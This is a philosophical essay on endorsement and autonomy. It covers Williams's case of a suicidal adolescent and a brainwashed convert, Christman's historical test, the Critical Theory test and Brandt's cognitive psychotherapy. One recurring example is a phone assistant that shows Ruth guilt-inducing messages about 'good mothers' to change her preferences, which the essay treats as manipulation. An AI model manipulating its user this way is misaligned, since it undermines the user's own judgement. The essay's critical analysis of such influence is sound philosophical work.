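Williams's harder case is Susan, a despairing adolescent who has just attempted suicide. She does not believe that things will look different in three months, or perhaps she believes it but does not care, because she does not want to be there when they improve. If other people keep her alive, they seem to act in her real interest, and in six months she may well agree. Telling her more facts would not have been enough, because her disbelief in a better future and her lack of any wish to live are part of the condition from which she will recover. Her inability to see her interest is therefore, in Williams's words, "itself a symptom."

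Williams uses a second case to reject the general rule that a change is in a person's interest if she would say so afterwards. A religious group brainwashes someone, who comes to identify her interests with the group's. She can now talk at length about her new understanding and her former blindness, but nothing she says shows that the brainwashing was good for her. The same difficulty arises with any self-validating change, meaning one that causes the person to approve of it.

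Williams thought that giving up all talk of real interests would leave a problem unsolved, because even a sceptic has to distinguish a change that makes a person better off from one that merely suits everybody else. He remarks, for example, that the most dubious reason people have for saying a man would be better off dead is that they would be better off if he were.

### The general-incapacity condition

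Williams restricts when later approval counts. Suppose a person does not now accept that a change would be in his interest, but would come to accept this because of the change. His later approval shows that the change was in his interest only if he previously suffered from a general incapacity, the change removed or eased it, and this explains why his outlook altered. Williams admits that "general incapacity" is vague, but he attaches two definite ideas to it.

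The incapacity must be general, meaning that nobody has tailored it to the change they recommend. If Susan is ill, her illness should show in matters other than whether to go on living. She might expect to fail an exam that she then passes easily, or be sure that an old friend won't call on an evening when the friend does. An observer could record these mistakes without taking a view on whether she should want to live. The convert, by contrast, may have judged her colleagues shrewdly and managed her money well before she met the group. Her supposed blindness was only to the group's merit, and the group's only evidence of it was that she had not joined.

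It must also be a real incapacity, since a person can come to acknowledge something new without having lacked any ability before. Williams requires that the missing ability be one we expect people in such cultural circumstances to have as part of functioning effectively. This requirement excludes cases that generality alone would allow. Suppose a drug makes a man love counting things. His earlier indifference was general, since he had no wish to count tiles, coins or blades of grass. But people can function well without loving to count, so his gratitude for the drug does not show that taking it was in his interest.

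Since Williams relies on a standard of human functioning, which he openly calls normative, he considers why he should not leave approval out and say from the start that a change is in someone's interest if it brings them closer to normal functioning. He answers that many things are in a person's interest without being necessary to their functioning. To function, people need the capacity, including the basic patterns of motivation, to pursue some of the things that are good for them. Once Susan recovers, it may be in her interest to study architecture or to move to another city. Nobody could deduce these interests from a description of a healthy human being, but she is now in a position to work them out.

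This is the most useful idea in the passage for anyone who wants to keep an endorsement test. The standard of functioning determines whether a person is fit to judge, and she then decides the particular questions herself. But somebody has to say which abilities people need, and the reference to cultural circumstances leaves plenty of room for disagreement. A devout community might expect every adult to recognise religious authority and regard an unbeliever as impaired. The usual candidates, such as the ability to understand and weigh information, look less partisan, though each needs closer examination.

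The condition may also be too strict. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, uses Ronald Dworkin's reluctant piano pupil to separate approving of one's life from working out for oneself what makes it valuable, both of which Dworkin valued. The pupil did not choose the piano but later came to approve of it freely. Small children are generally bad at imagining the rewards of long practice, so he had a general incapacity. However, growing up removed it, not the lessons. On Williams's wording, the pupil's approval would therefore fail to show that the lessons were in his interest, which seems harsh.

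We could relax the condition and require only that the person be free of general incapacity when he approves, whatever freed him from it. The pupil would then pass, but so would a convert whose indoctrination changed her view of the group and left her general capacities intact. To exclude her, we would have to consider how she came to approve, as Williams later did in his Critical Theory test, which discounts acceptance of a power when that power produced the acceptance.

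### The demand for a theory of error

Williams holds that talk of real interests is "purely ideological" unless it comes with a theory of error, a substantive account of how people may fail to recognise those interests. The account is useful only if it is in place before anyone relies on it to overrule a particular verdict. Suppose Ruth's assistant has good evidence that people who have slept for less than five hours overestimate what they will manage the next day. When Ruth has slept that little, it gives less weight both to her claim that she can scroll until two and be fine in the morning and to her promise to go running at six. If the assistant's makers instead called her overtired whenever she asked it to remove the lock, "overtired" would mean only that she disagreed with them.

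Aristotle explained error by bad upbringing, which gives people the habit of pursuing the wrong pleasures. The philosopher A. W. Moore, in a commentary printed with Williams's text, compares the training they missed to the training people need to read or use numbers. The comparison makes the theory attractive, because an adult who can't read lacks something whether or not he minds. But Aristotle also believed that nearly every free man has an inner drive toward a life of civic virtue. Williams complains that Aristotle did not say enough about how a bad upbringing frustrates this drive, and so did not make clear why it would still be in a badly brought-up man's interest to be different.

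If Aristotle could not manage this even with his strong assumptions about nature, Williams saw little reason to think anyone now could. Evolutionary biology is no substitute, since it deals with fitness, the likelihood that an individual will leave offspring, not how well the individual's life goes. Psychology is a better prospect, but Williams noticed that some psychological theories seem to support an ethical outlook only because they already contain one. If a therapist's idea of a healthy mind includes kindness, the fact that her healthy patients are kind is no evidence that kindness is good for them. Williams thought the ethical content of such theories might make them more helpful to patients, but that it prevented them from providing an independent account of well-being.

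In the master's thesis *Self-Respecting Practical Reason*, Roberts (2001) argues that Williams gives up too soon. Roberts agrees that nobody can view human life from outside and read off how people ought to live. But Roberts thinks an account of real interests could still apply to everyone if it started from human life as people experience it, and that such an account would include self-respect. People who despise themselves, or who can never forgive themselves a failure, may reason flawlessly from their existing motives and still be wrong about what is good for them. Roberts traces such errors largely to upbringing and social surroundings. Like Scrooge, who needed a conversion and not an argument, a person may therefore have a reason to change that she could not reach by reasoning.

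It is very plausible that most people's lives go worse without self-respect. But Roberts's proposal has a drawback as a way of certifying a judge, because it partly specifies which motives a person must have to see her interests correctly. If we pick judges for their self-respect, their approval of self-respecting lives cannot count as further evidence in favour of such lives.

Williams was pessimistic about a very ambitious project, showing that an ethical life is in every person's interest. Susan's rescuers could explain her error without a theory of the good life. An account of how despair distorts a person's expectations, and how those expectations change as it lifts, would be enough.

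### Whether Williams was writing about either Dworkin

Williams does not mention Gerald or Ronald Dworkin in his discussion of Susan and the convert, and neither appears in the chapter's notes or the index. He does cite Frankfurt's 1971 article in the notes to his opening chapter. In the preface, he thanks Ronald Dworkin as a "friendly, searching, and always unsatisfied critic," but Dworkin did not publish his main lectures on endorsement until 1990.

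Williams and Ronald Dworkin did argue with each other for years, including in joint seminars at Oxford in the late 1980s and at a conference in New York in 1998. *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz 2023) reconstructs their dispute over whether liberty and equality must conflict. In 1989 Williams also published "Dworkin on Community and Critical Interests", a reply to an article of Ronald Dworkin's about liberal community. He left notes on their discussions and seminars, but these were not in a publishable form, according to Patricia Williams's preface to his posthumous *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). The case of the convert comes from the earlier book, so using it against either Dworkin applies Williams's argument to a target he did not choose for it.

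Applying Williams's objection takes some care, because he was asking whether a change is in a person's interest, whereas Gerald Dworkin was asking whether a preference is her own. The convert is also not a straightforward counterexample to either Gerald or Ronald Dworkin. Gerald Dworkin would say that her reflection lacked procedural independence. Ronald Dworkin would say that the group had reduced her ability to assess her new life, and he could add that her endorsement would not make a worthless life good for her.

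Both Dworkins therefore reach the right verdict on the convert, but justifying it is difficult. Ronald Dworkin accepts the piano pupil's later approval and rejects the convert's, although in each case somebody imposed a change that the person came to welcome. He needs to show that the pupil can still judge and the convert can't, without relying on the fact that piano lessons are good and brainwashing is bad.

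### The argument in steps

Set out in full and adapted to preferences, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person's approval gives us reason to count a preference as her own only if we have reason to think that her judging capacity is in good order.
2. Some changes, such as brainwashing, alter a person's judging capacity so that she approves of the change and of the preferences that came with it.
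3. Someone who has undergone such a change can approve as sincerely and firmly as someone who has recovered from an illness.
4. Her approval is therefore not enough to show that her judging capacity is in good order.
5. If our reason for trusting her capacity is that it approves the right preferences, we must already know which preferences are right, and her approval adds nothing.
6. So her approval gives us reason to count a preference as her own only if we have some other ground for trusting her capacity, and for that we need an independent specification.

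An independent specification describes the judging capacity without mentioning which preferences that capacity ought to approve. Without one, the endorsement test faces the circularity objection that it presupposes what it should establish, because we can certify its judge only by the test itself or by its verdicts. The objection does not rule out such a specification, and if one exists, approval can be good evidence.

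### Three states of one person

Complete knowledge of what a person would approve of under every possible change would not remove the problem. Combining the cases of Susan and the convert shows why. In her present state, *P*, Susan is in despair and believes that she sees her life as it really is. After her crisis, she might end up in either of two other states. In the treated state, *T*, she has recovered with ordinary medical care. In the indoctrinated state, *I*, a sect has taken her in and brainwashed her. Let *E*(*s*,*t*) = 1 if Susan, when she is in state *s*, approves of being in state *t*, and 0 otherwise.

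| Susan's state when she judges | Approves of *P* (present) | Approves of *T* (treated) | Approves of *I* (indoctrinated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* (present) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *T* (treated) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *I* (indoctrinated) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we use later approval, so a change passes if Susan would approve of it once it had happened. *E*(*T*,*T*) and *E*(*I*,*I*) are both 1, so the treatment and the brainwashing both pass. If we use present approval instead, *E*(*P*,*T*) and *E*(*P*,*I*) are both 0, so neither passes, and Susan's rescuers have no more support than the sect. If we require both kinds of approval, neither change passes, and if we accept either kind, both do.

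If we let the two later Susans judge each other, the treated one will think the indoctrinated one has lost her mind, and the indoctrinated one will think the treated one is still blind. A vote among all three would give each state one approval.

A cleverer rule would not help if approvals were all it had to go on. Swap *T* and *I* throughout the table, and every number stays the same:

*E*(*T*,*T*) = *E*(*I*,*I*), *E*(*P*,*T*) = *E*(*P*,*I*), *E*(*T*,*P*) = *E*(*I*,*P*), *E*(*T*,*I*) = *E*(*I*,*T*).

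Any rule that uses only the pattern of approvals must therefore give the same verdict on treatment as on brainwashing, however complicated the rule is and even if it gives special weight to Susan's present state.

Real cases are rarely so symmetrical. Recovered patients often have mixed feelings about their treatment, and some converts have doubts. But a difference in how people approve helps only if we have reason to think it is associated with good judgement. If approval came in degrees, the indoctrinated Susan might approve of her state at 0.95 and the recovered Susan of hers at 0.7, so under a rule that favoured the stronger approval, she would join the sect.

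Williams's condition adds a variable that the table leaves out. Let *C* = 1 if a change removes a general incapacity and 0 if it does not. *C* is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the brainwashing, and it is the only variable that differs between them. To find *C*, someone has to know about Susan's abilities, not just her approvals.

Her approval still matters, because *C* shows only that she has become able to judge. The recovered Susan may be glad that the doctors kept her alive but sorry that her parents moved her to another school while she was ill. She is equally competent to assess both decisions, so *C* alone does not establish which one she approves of.

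### Coherence with the rest of the self

A defender of the endorsement test can reply that no single approval was supposed to certify itself. On this view, the judge is the whole person, with the memories, friendships, plans and values she has built up over many years, and a preference is her own if it fits with them. The recovered Susan's wish to live fits with nearly everything she cared about before her illness, while the sect's doctrine fits only with what the sect has taught her. If so, the two approvals differ, and the table doesn't show the difference because it records each as a 1.

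This reply is strong against crude manipulation. If a hypnotist makes Ruth despise her phone, her new contempt will clash with her fondness for the photographs on it and her habit of ringing her sister. But the more thorough the manipulation, the better it does on a test of coherence. Suppose Susan has ten settled commitments and the sect reverses one of them. The reversed commitment will conflict with the other nine, and the test will catch it. If the sect reverses all ten, there may be no conflict to find. Her other beliefs will also give the doctrine plenty of support, but because they all came from the sect, they will add little to each other's credibility.

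The defender could instead ask for coherence with the person's outlook before anyone interfered. For Susan, this means her outlook a year ago, not on the day of the attempt. That is surely the right comparison, but it is right because she was well a year ago, which is a claim about her capacity. The same rule gives the wrong result for someone who grew up inside the sect, because leaving would conflict with almost everything she has ever believed. Roberts raises a similar problem about people whose whole identity depends on a faulty view of their own worth. Their attitudes may be perfectly coherent, and a sudden flash of self-respect would conflict with the rest.

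Williams had another reason to distrust coherence as a mark of good judgement. He shared Isaiah Berlin's view that human values conflict by their nature, and Queloz explains that both men thought this happens within one person as well as between groups. A person with a wide range of values will find that some of them conflict. The recovered Susan might want both to stay near her mother and to go away to university, and she would lose something whichever she chose. The sect may have taught the indoctrinated Susan to rank everything below obedience, in which case she never faces such conflicts and would count as the better judge if coherence were the measure.

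Ronald Dworkin would have resisted this line of thought. He regarded integrity among a person's concepts as a value in itself, and he complained that people too often use pluralism as an excuse for not working out which understanding of each value is right. He has a point, since some inner conflicts come from muddle that more thought would clear up. But a person needs good judgement to tell the conflicts she should resolve from those she has to live with, so the absence of conflict can't be the test of whether her judgement is good.

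### Wholehearted commitment

Frankfurt's later theory offers a different reply. It holds that a person makes a desire her own by being wholly satisfied with it, wherever the satisfaction came from. On this view, a committed convert's desires belong to her, and nobody needs to certify her judgement.

This is easier to defend than it sounds if the question is what the convert now stands for. After twenty years in the group, she may have a marriage, friends and work there, and no other life to go back to. Suppose her relatives seize her and pressure her until she thanks them. They will have imposed a change that she rejected beforehand and approved of afterwards, which is what the group did to her. In the table, *E*(*I*,*T*) = 0 and *E*(*T*,*T*) = 1, just as *E*(*P*,*I*) = 0 and *E*(*I*,*I*) = 1. The relatives may still be right that she would be better off, but her gratitude does not prove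 it. As with Robinson's drinking, being right would not by itself give them the authority to act.

Wholeheartedness helps much less when someone must choose between changes in advance. On the day of Susan's crisis, two future Susans are possible, and each would be wholly satisfied with her own outlook, so their satisfaction gives no reason to bring about one rather than the other.

A person can also judge well without being wholehearted. Roberts describes a "self-doubter" whose values reflect a proper recognition of herself as a person, and who judges that she is living by them. But she doubts both that judgement and whether her values are right. Roberts thinks the self-doubter lacks a basic confidence that she ought to have, and perhaps she does. It would still be strange to trust the convert's opinion of her own life over the self-doubter's opinion of hers because the convert never hesitates.

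### Whether the circle affects truth or only proof

A more modest reply is that approval can be sound even though it can't prove its own soundness. If the recovered Susan judges well, her approval is a good guide to her interests, even if she could never demonstrate this to the sect. Alston's defence of perception as a source of belief had the same structure.

This is correct about Susan. Her rescuers can be right that living is in her interest even when they could not convince her. Williams makes a similar point about dreaming in a note to the chapter. In many situations where people may go wrong, they can improve their information by inquiring further and learn how to avoid being deceived, but dreamers cannot. A correct account of what is wrong with dreamers' beliefs also explains why they cannot apply it while they are asleep. Similarly, a true theory of despair might explain why Susan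 could not use it when she needed it, and her rejection of the theory would then be no evidence against it.

The reply works only if "judging well" has a meaning independent of the verdicts. If we define good judgement and the right preferences in terms of each other, there is no hidden fact about Susan that we are failing to prove. So anyone who claims that the circle affects only proof must still supply the independent specification, at least in outline, to say what we can't prove.

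The sect's members can also use the comparison with dreaming, saying that outsiders are asleep and so cannot recognise the truth when they hear it. Each account explains in advance why the other side will not accept it. To choose between them, we would need evidence that someone could collect without first deciding whether Susan should want to live or whether the sect is right. For example, if she is in despair, she should be bad at predicting how much she will enjoy next week, and her friends could record her predictions and check them.

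## Judging a preference by how it was formed

The treated Susan and the indoctrinated Susan approve of themselves equally firmly, but they came to do so in different ways. An outsider could find out what happened to each without deciding whether Susan ought to want to live or whether the sect's doctrine is true. So perhaps we should examine the history of a preference instead of trying to certify the person who judges it.

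Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence is partly a test of how a preference was formed, since it discounts approval that comes from manipulation. To apply it, we must be able to tell manipulation from education.

### Manipulation and education

Suppose Ruth could come to disapprove of her scrolling either because her assistant shows her its message about good mothers every night for a month or because she takes an evening class on sleep. Most people would call the first manipulation and the second education. If their only reason is that the class teaches something worth learning, they are judging what she learned, and how she learned it plays no part in their judgment.

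We cannot tell whether a preference is a person's own by asking whether she consented to the process that formed it, or whether that process appealed to her reason. Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, points out that most pupils enter education under some kind of coercion. A good teacher makes the coercion unnecessary, but only by replacing it with other powers of persuasion. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction." A girl may come to love poetry because she adores the woman who teaches it, and few people would conclude that her love of poetry is not her own.

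A more promising idea is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief, in which case philosophers call the method unsafe. The nightly messages could have convinced a tired Ruth that good mothers stay up until two, so their convincing her of something is no evidence that it is true. But to apply this test, we first have to say what the method was.

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, shows how hard it can be to judge a belief by how it was formed. A critic says that her feminist commitments are the product of leftist indoctrination, since she would not hold them if she had been educated differently. On this account, her method was to believe whatever her political upbringing taught her, which is plainly unsafe. She replies that her method was to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, and that patriarchal beliefs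 come from the inferior method of trusting a false ideology. The critic can answer that only someone who already accepted feminism would describe the two methods that way. Srinivasan concludes that there is no principled way to tell methods apart that is independent of the beliefs in dispute.

This is a serious problem when people disagree about whole outlooks. It matters less for Ruth's messages, because somebody designed them. She and the assistant's makers could agree that the messages worked by repetition and by reaching her when she was too tired to argue, even if they disagreed about when mothers should go to bed.

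*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) gives a reason to think that no list of forbidden methods for forming preferences will work. For any process that supposedly destroys a person's autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices by that process. Ruth might pay a hypnotist to make her dislike her phone. Gerald Dworkin gives hypnotic suggestion as an example of a corrupting influence, but here it carries out her own plan. Whether a process is alien to her seems to depend partly on what she thinks of it.

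### Christman's historical account

Christman turned that thought into a test. In the original version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free from self-deception.

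Christman's later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, replaces resistance with alienation. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if knowing how it developed would make her disavow it. She need not have looked into its history, because the test concerns how she would feel if she did, considering one trait at a time. Alienation is stronger than regret, because it involves experiencing the trait as a constraint that seems to come from outside and wanting to be rid of it.

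Christman's main example is a revolutionary who was once kidnapped and tortured. She has suppressed the memory, but she remains devoted to her cause only because of what happened to her. Her devotion is not autonomous if she would disavow it on learning this. By contrast, a man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the character their strictness gave him. He passes the test because it concerns his attitude to the trait in light of its history, not his attitude to the history itself. Without this distinction, a good habit learned from a bad teacher could never count as one's own.

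The account also avoids the ambiguity in "identifying" with a desire. The man who wishes he were less stubborn passes its test because he would not repudiate his stubbornness, but an addict who wants his craving gone fails it.

Suppose someone tells Ruth that she began to approve of the lock only after a month of messages. Her approval no longer counts if she is furious and wants the lock removed, but it still counts if she shrugs and says she would have put up with worse to get her mornings back. Both results seem right, and neither depends on a view about when she ought to sleep.

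The brainwashed convert is a harder case because she will thank the group even after someone tells her how it changed her mind. In 1991, Christman objected to a similar proposal by the philosopher Robert Young on the grounds that conditioning could be strong enough to persist after the victim discovered it. He also argued that checking whether a desire fits the rest of a person's character would not help, because brainwashers could manipulate an entire life coherently. He therefore requires that nothing distort the reflection itself by guaranteeing its result. His examples of distorting factors are drugs, intimidation and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions.

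This requirement excludes the convert, but it concerns her judgement when she reflects, not the origin of her desire, so the test is no longer purely historical. Mele reports that Christman, in correspondence, wanted the rationality condition to cover a person's present thinking as well as her thinking while the desire developed.

The condition is at least neutral about content, because a process that guarantees approval is suspect whatever the person ends up approving. But few influences guarantee approval, and schooling can be more or less restrictive. A convent school might let girls question everything except the existence of God. Someone would have to decide whether that is restrictive enough to disqualify a graduate's approval of her faith. Christman concedes that the condition needs refining, since everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted.

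Reflection can also go wrong without a manipulator. Christman describes the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to Arabella. When Jude reflects on his jealousy, his Christian upbringing leads him to mistake it for a friend's concern, and he becomes alienated from his own love. If Jude applied the historical test one trait at a time, the result might depend on which trait he examined first. If he started with his love, his scruples might lead him to disavow it, but if he started with how he came by the scruples, he might disavow those instead.

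### The Critical Theory test

We usually treat people's acceptance of a social order that disadvantages them as a point in its favour, but Williams asked when it is not. He began with the principle that people's acceptance of an unequal distribution of power does not justify it if the basic cause of that acceptance is the power of those who benefit. He called the resulting line of criticism the Critical Theory test, after the tradition of social criticism associated with the Frankfurt School.

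As it stands, the principle can be accused of the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. It would also count against most of what people learn at school. Williams agreed that a belief can be sound even when somebody's power caused it. His revised test is whether a group would give up a belief if its members properly understood how they had come to hold it.

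Williams addresses a question close to Christman's, and it raises a similar difficulty. Almost any belief will survive if people judge it by all their existing beliefs, but outsiders who judge it by their own standards will merely be preferring their own values. Williams proposes starting from what people now believe and following a line of criticism that they could carry out themselves.

*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi, 2024), a paper on political legitimacy, gives an example that suits the test, the belief in a patriarchal family that "father knows best." Suppose Clara grows up thinking it right that her father controls her wages. Williams's four steps apply to her case as follows.

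1. Clara believes that the arrangement is just.
2. She realises that she believes this only because her father and uncles trained her to.
3. She sees that they are in a position to tell her that it is just only if it really is, because their authority comes from the arrangement itself.
4. She sees that her father would believe in his own authority anyway, since he grew up with the same training and does well out of it. His teaching therefore has a good explanation that does not require the arrangement to be just.

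Clara discovers that her only reason for believing in the arrangement was her father's word, and that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. She need not think that he is lying, and Williams allows that the instructors may be entirely sincere.

Because of the word "only", the second step fails if Clara has a reason that does not rest on her father's authority, such as having seen that he is careful with money and she is not. She also cannot establish the fourth step just by noticing that he benefits. Williams warns that an arrangement does not necessarily exist to suit the powerful just because it suits them.

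Clara's father also taught her multiplication, and she had no more choice about that. Williams gives two reasons why mathematics lessons survive the same scrutiny. First, people would have no obvious reason to teach mathematics unless there were a good chance that it was true. Clara's father might have wanted an obedient daughter, but he had nothing to gain from telling her that seven eights are 56 rather than 54. Second, she could work out from the lessons how to check them without him. She can lay out seven rows of eight beans and count them, but nothing she learned about her father's authority gave her a way to check it.

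This contrast is the best answer so far to the question about manipulation and education. The class on sleep could teach Ruth to keep a diary of her nights and moods, which might show that the teacher was wrong about her, whereas the nightly messages give her nothing to check. We can see this difference without assuming that early nights are good for her.

However, the difference is one of degree. A literature teacher can show pupils how to read a poem closely, but not how to verify that it is good in the way Clara can verify a product. Much moral education is more like the poetry lesson. Williams accepts that people do not agree on which methods of inquiry lead to moral truth. So the lack of a check is not enough on its own to discredit a lesson. Clara has stronger grounds for doubting her father's lesson because his interest and upbringing also explain why he taught it.

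People may also disagree about what counts as a check. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, criticises the sharp line that Williams draws elsewhere between scientific and ethical outlooks, and discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a king who grew up believing that the world began with him. The philosopher G. E. Moore might convert the king to another view, but he probably could not prove that view from premises the king accepts. Clara's case avoids this problem because she and her father agree that counting the beans is a check.

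### Error without a theory of moral truth

To reach the fourth step, Clara needs a theory of error, here an account of how people come to believe they have an authority that they may lack. She can give one without a theory of moral truth, which would explain what makes an arrangement just or how anyone could know that it was. Similarly, if Roxanne discovers that someone has glued the needle of her petrol gauge at "full", she can stop trusting the gauge without knowing how much petrol is in the tank.

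Jürgen Habermas, another critic of power, tried to supply more by proposing that a belief is sound if people could have accepted it in a discussion free from improper power. Williams replied that nobody can say adequately, in general and in advance, which kinds of power are improper, because the force of an argument is itself a kind of power. Habermas's proposal, like an endorsement test, needs an independent account of what counts as good judging. Williams's test doesn't need one because he uses it only to show that a particular source lacks the authority people claim for it.

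The glued gauge does not show that the tank is empty, but Williams thinks people in Clara's position can go further and conclude that the arrangement is unjust. Clara already knew her father had power over her. Once the justification is gone, only his power remains, and someone who holds power over another person owes her a justification.

Preferences have no comparable default. Suppose the same training made Clara like housework. If she discovers this, her approval of this preference may lose its value as evidence, but it does not follow that she dislikes housework or that she ought to.

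### The contented slaves

Williams applied the idea to desires in an essay on political freedom from about the same time. He considered a simple measure of freedom, the ratio between what people want to do and what others prevent them from doing. By this measure, if a man wants to do ten things and his master prevents six of them, the master can make him just as free by getting him to stop wanting those six things as by allowing them. Williams imagined a group of contented slaves who want nothing that slavery denies them. By the same measure, they are free, and reformers who tell them what they are missing take their freedom away.

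Williams rejected any conception of freedom with this result. One way to avoid it is to count the desires people ought to have, but that requires an approved list, and in the extreme case someone could use the list to justify forcing people to be free. The other way is to ask why the slaves lack a desire we would expect them to have. If they do not want freedom because their masters have kept them from hearing of any other life, then coercion produced the contentment that makes the coercion look harmless. Williams thought this principle entirely sound, but he expected it to be hard to show that the explanation was correct in an actual case.

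The slaves' new wish to leave also comes from what others told them, in this case the reformers, just as students' beliefs come from teachers. But the test can still distinguish this wish from their earlier contentment. A slave who learns that he wants freedom because a visitor described it to him has no obvious reason to stop wanting it, while one who learns that he was content because his master hid the alternatives may well stop being content.

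Some slaves might hear everything and remain content. The test would then give us no reason to discount their contentment, but it would not follow that anyone had the right to own them.

### Filtering out what power has produced

Political scientists often measure a government's legitimacy by how well its rule matches the values of the people it governs. A government can improve this match by changing people's values instead of its policies. Rossi therefore proposes that, before counting people's preferences, we set aside support that rests on beliefs a power structure has produced in its own favour.

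Rossi objects to such beliefs because they are unreliable, not because they are unfair. A scholar may be the best critic of their own work, but a journal editor would still be reckless to rely on an author's review of their own paper. Disregarding that review does not show that the paper is bad. Similarly, historians and ethnographers can debunk the stories about ethnic origins that were officially used to support apartheid, but an institution is not bad merely because one story supporting it has been debunked.

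The filter is harder to use than the analogy suggests. Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a company town approve of the company, but 50 of those 80 do so only because of lessons it ran in the local school. Discarding those 50 approvals leaves 30, against 20 objections. But if a rival firm's propaganda won over 15 of the objectors, their objections should be discarded too, making the count 30 to 5. Rossi's criterion concerns power that justifies itself, so it would not obviously exclude those 15.

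Power also shapes many preferences less directly. The butler Stevens, whom Vice used as a counterexample to Gerald Dworkin, learned his ideal of service largely from his father and other butlers, although it was employers who benefited. Rossi expects that in most real cases, history and culture similarly obscure the influence of power, and recommends more suspicion the more unequally a society distributes power.

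Some theorists reject the filter altogether. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, whose argument Rossi discusses, follow Max Weber in holding that power can be legitimate even if it generates its own support. They argue that Williams can deny this only by adding a moral premise or assuming his own idea of politics. Rossi replies that the fault lies in what people can know. If their rulers have distorted their understanding of society, they cannot tell whether they live under a genuine political order or under domination that looks like one. Rossi's reply avoids the moral premise, but someone must still decide how much distortion is too much.

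Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, accepts that the test identifies a fault in how people form beliefs, but argues that this makes it a poor guide to domination. A state's power can produce support as a by-product, without coercing the supporters. For example, citizens may be proud of their country's rule over a distant colony and support the government because that rule has become part of their identity. Their support fails the test because the state's power produced it, even though nobody threatened or indoctrinated them. Aytac would revise the test to exclude only acceptance that results from domination.

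Aytac's criticism is a persuasive objection to Williams's theory of the state, and it also shows why we should be careful about applying the test to preferences. A citizen's pride is poor evidence that the colony is well governed, but it may still be fully her own. We can discredit her judgement that the empire is admirable without showing that her attachment to it is not her own.

### What a clean history leaves open

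Even if a person's approval passes every test of its origins, we still need a reason to trust it. Rossi says that the absence of flaws does not by itself justify a belief, and suggests, as a question for research, the further premise that people who live under a power are best placed to understand its effects. This is plausible for many effects, since miners know what the dust does to their lungs. But the premise is about how well people judge, and passing the tests of origins does not show that they judge well.

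Srinivasan considers whether a good origin could be enough even if nobody could prove it was good. On this view, people whose upbringing gave them a reliable outlook can know things that others cannot, and can use that outlook to explain why the others are mistaken. She calls their advantage genealogical luck. She admits that the reasoning is circular, and that people with an unreliable outlook can use the same reasoning to claim that they are the lucky ones, as Susan's sect would.

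A person whose endorsement was badly formed may also come to endorse the same preference in a better way. Suppose Ruth finds out about the messages, turns them off and removes the lock. She compares her late nights with her mornings for a month, then asks for the lock back. The messages do not discredit this second approval, though they made her first one worthless as evidence.

On the day of her crisis, Susan's wish to die presents the opposite problem. Nobody taught it to her and nobody's power depends on it, so it passes the Critical Theory test more easily than most people's political views would. If a doctor explained how her illness had produced the wish, she might not disavow it, because in her despair the explanation would seem irrelevant. To discount the wish, the doctor has to show that her judgment is impaired.

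## Can the judging capacity be described without naming the right answers?

A doctor who wants to discount Susan's wish to die needs a description of sound judgement that he can apply before he considers the wish itself. Anyone deciding which of Ruth's verdicts on her evenings to trust needs one too. Such a description has to meet three requirements.

A description of the judging capacity must be neutral, so it can't list the preferences a good judge approves. "She can remember what she did last week" is neutral, but "she can see that sleep matters more than videos" is not. It must also be testable on matters other than the disputed preference. For example, observers could check whether Ruth remembers last week by comparing her account with her calendar. Finally, it must be decisive, so that we can usually use it to determine whether a person is fit to judge, or which of her conflicting judgements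 to rely on. A rule that anyone awake is fit to judge would be neutral and easy to test, but it would not be decisive, because Ruth is awake both at one in the morning, when she says the night is hers to waste, and on Sunday, when she says she wants to stop.

A decisive specification need not determine what the judge concludes. If it did, there would be no point in asking her.

Williams similarly required any psychological theory meant to give ethics a foundation to be independent of ethical assumptions, determinate in its results, and favourable to some kind of ethical life. A specification of a competent judge doesn't have to meet the last requirement, so it might succeed where Williams expected the larger theory to fail.

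It is hard to describe the judging capacity in a way that is both neutral and decisive. The paper *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that undemanding accounts of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while demanding ones exclude people we ordinarily call autonomous. It concludes that no procedure of rational reflection makes a person autonomous, and that her actions must instead come from what she cares about. But the brainwashed convert cares deeply about her group, so anyone who wants to discount her approval still has a reason to look for a judging capacity.

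### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Perhaps a good judge is simply someone who reasons correctly and knows the facts. Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not a treatment. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person tests a desire by repeatedly picturing the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may influence her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced states such as relaxation, since these could bring in somebody's values. The desire is rational if it would survive the procedure, and irrational otherwise.

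Suppose Ruth spends several evenings, just before eleven, picturing herself the next afternoon, reading the same email three times and snapping at her daughter. Nobody tells her that good mothers are asleep by now. Her urge to scroll is irrational if it fades after this exercise and rational if it persists. The procedure is neutral because nothing in it implies that she ought to go to bed.

However, a desire can persist because facts don't affect it. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing will extinguish them, and he classed those desires as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater's desire would then be rational even though he knows the dangers, as would the craving of an alcoholic who has already lost his family, job and friends. Ruth's scrolling might turn out to be irrational under this procedure if it were a mild habit, but it would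 probably count as rational if it were a severe compulsion.

Sennett suggests using three classes instead of two. Desires that facts would weaken are irrational, those that facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those that facts would not change are neither. This is more sensible, but it doesn't classify a compulsion as either rational or irrational, and compulsions are where Ruth most needs a verdict.

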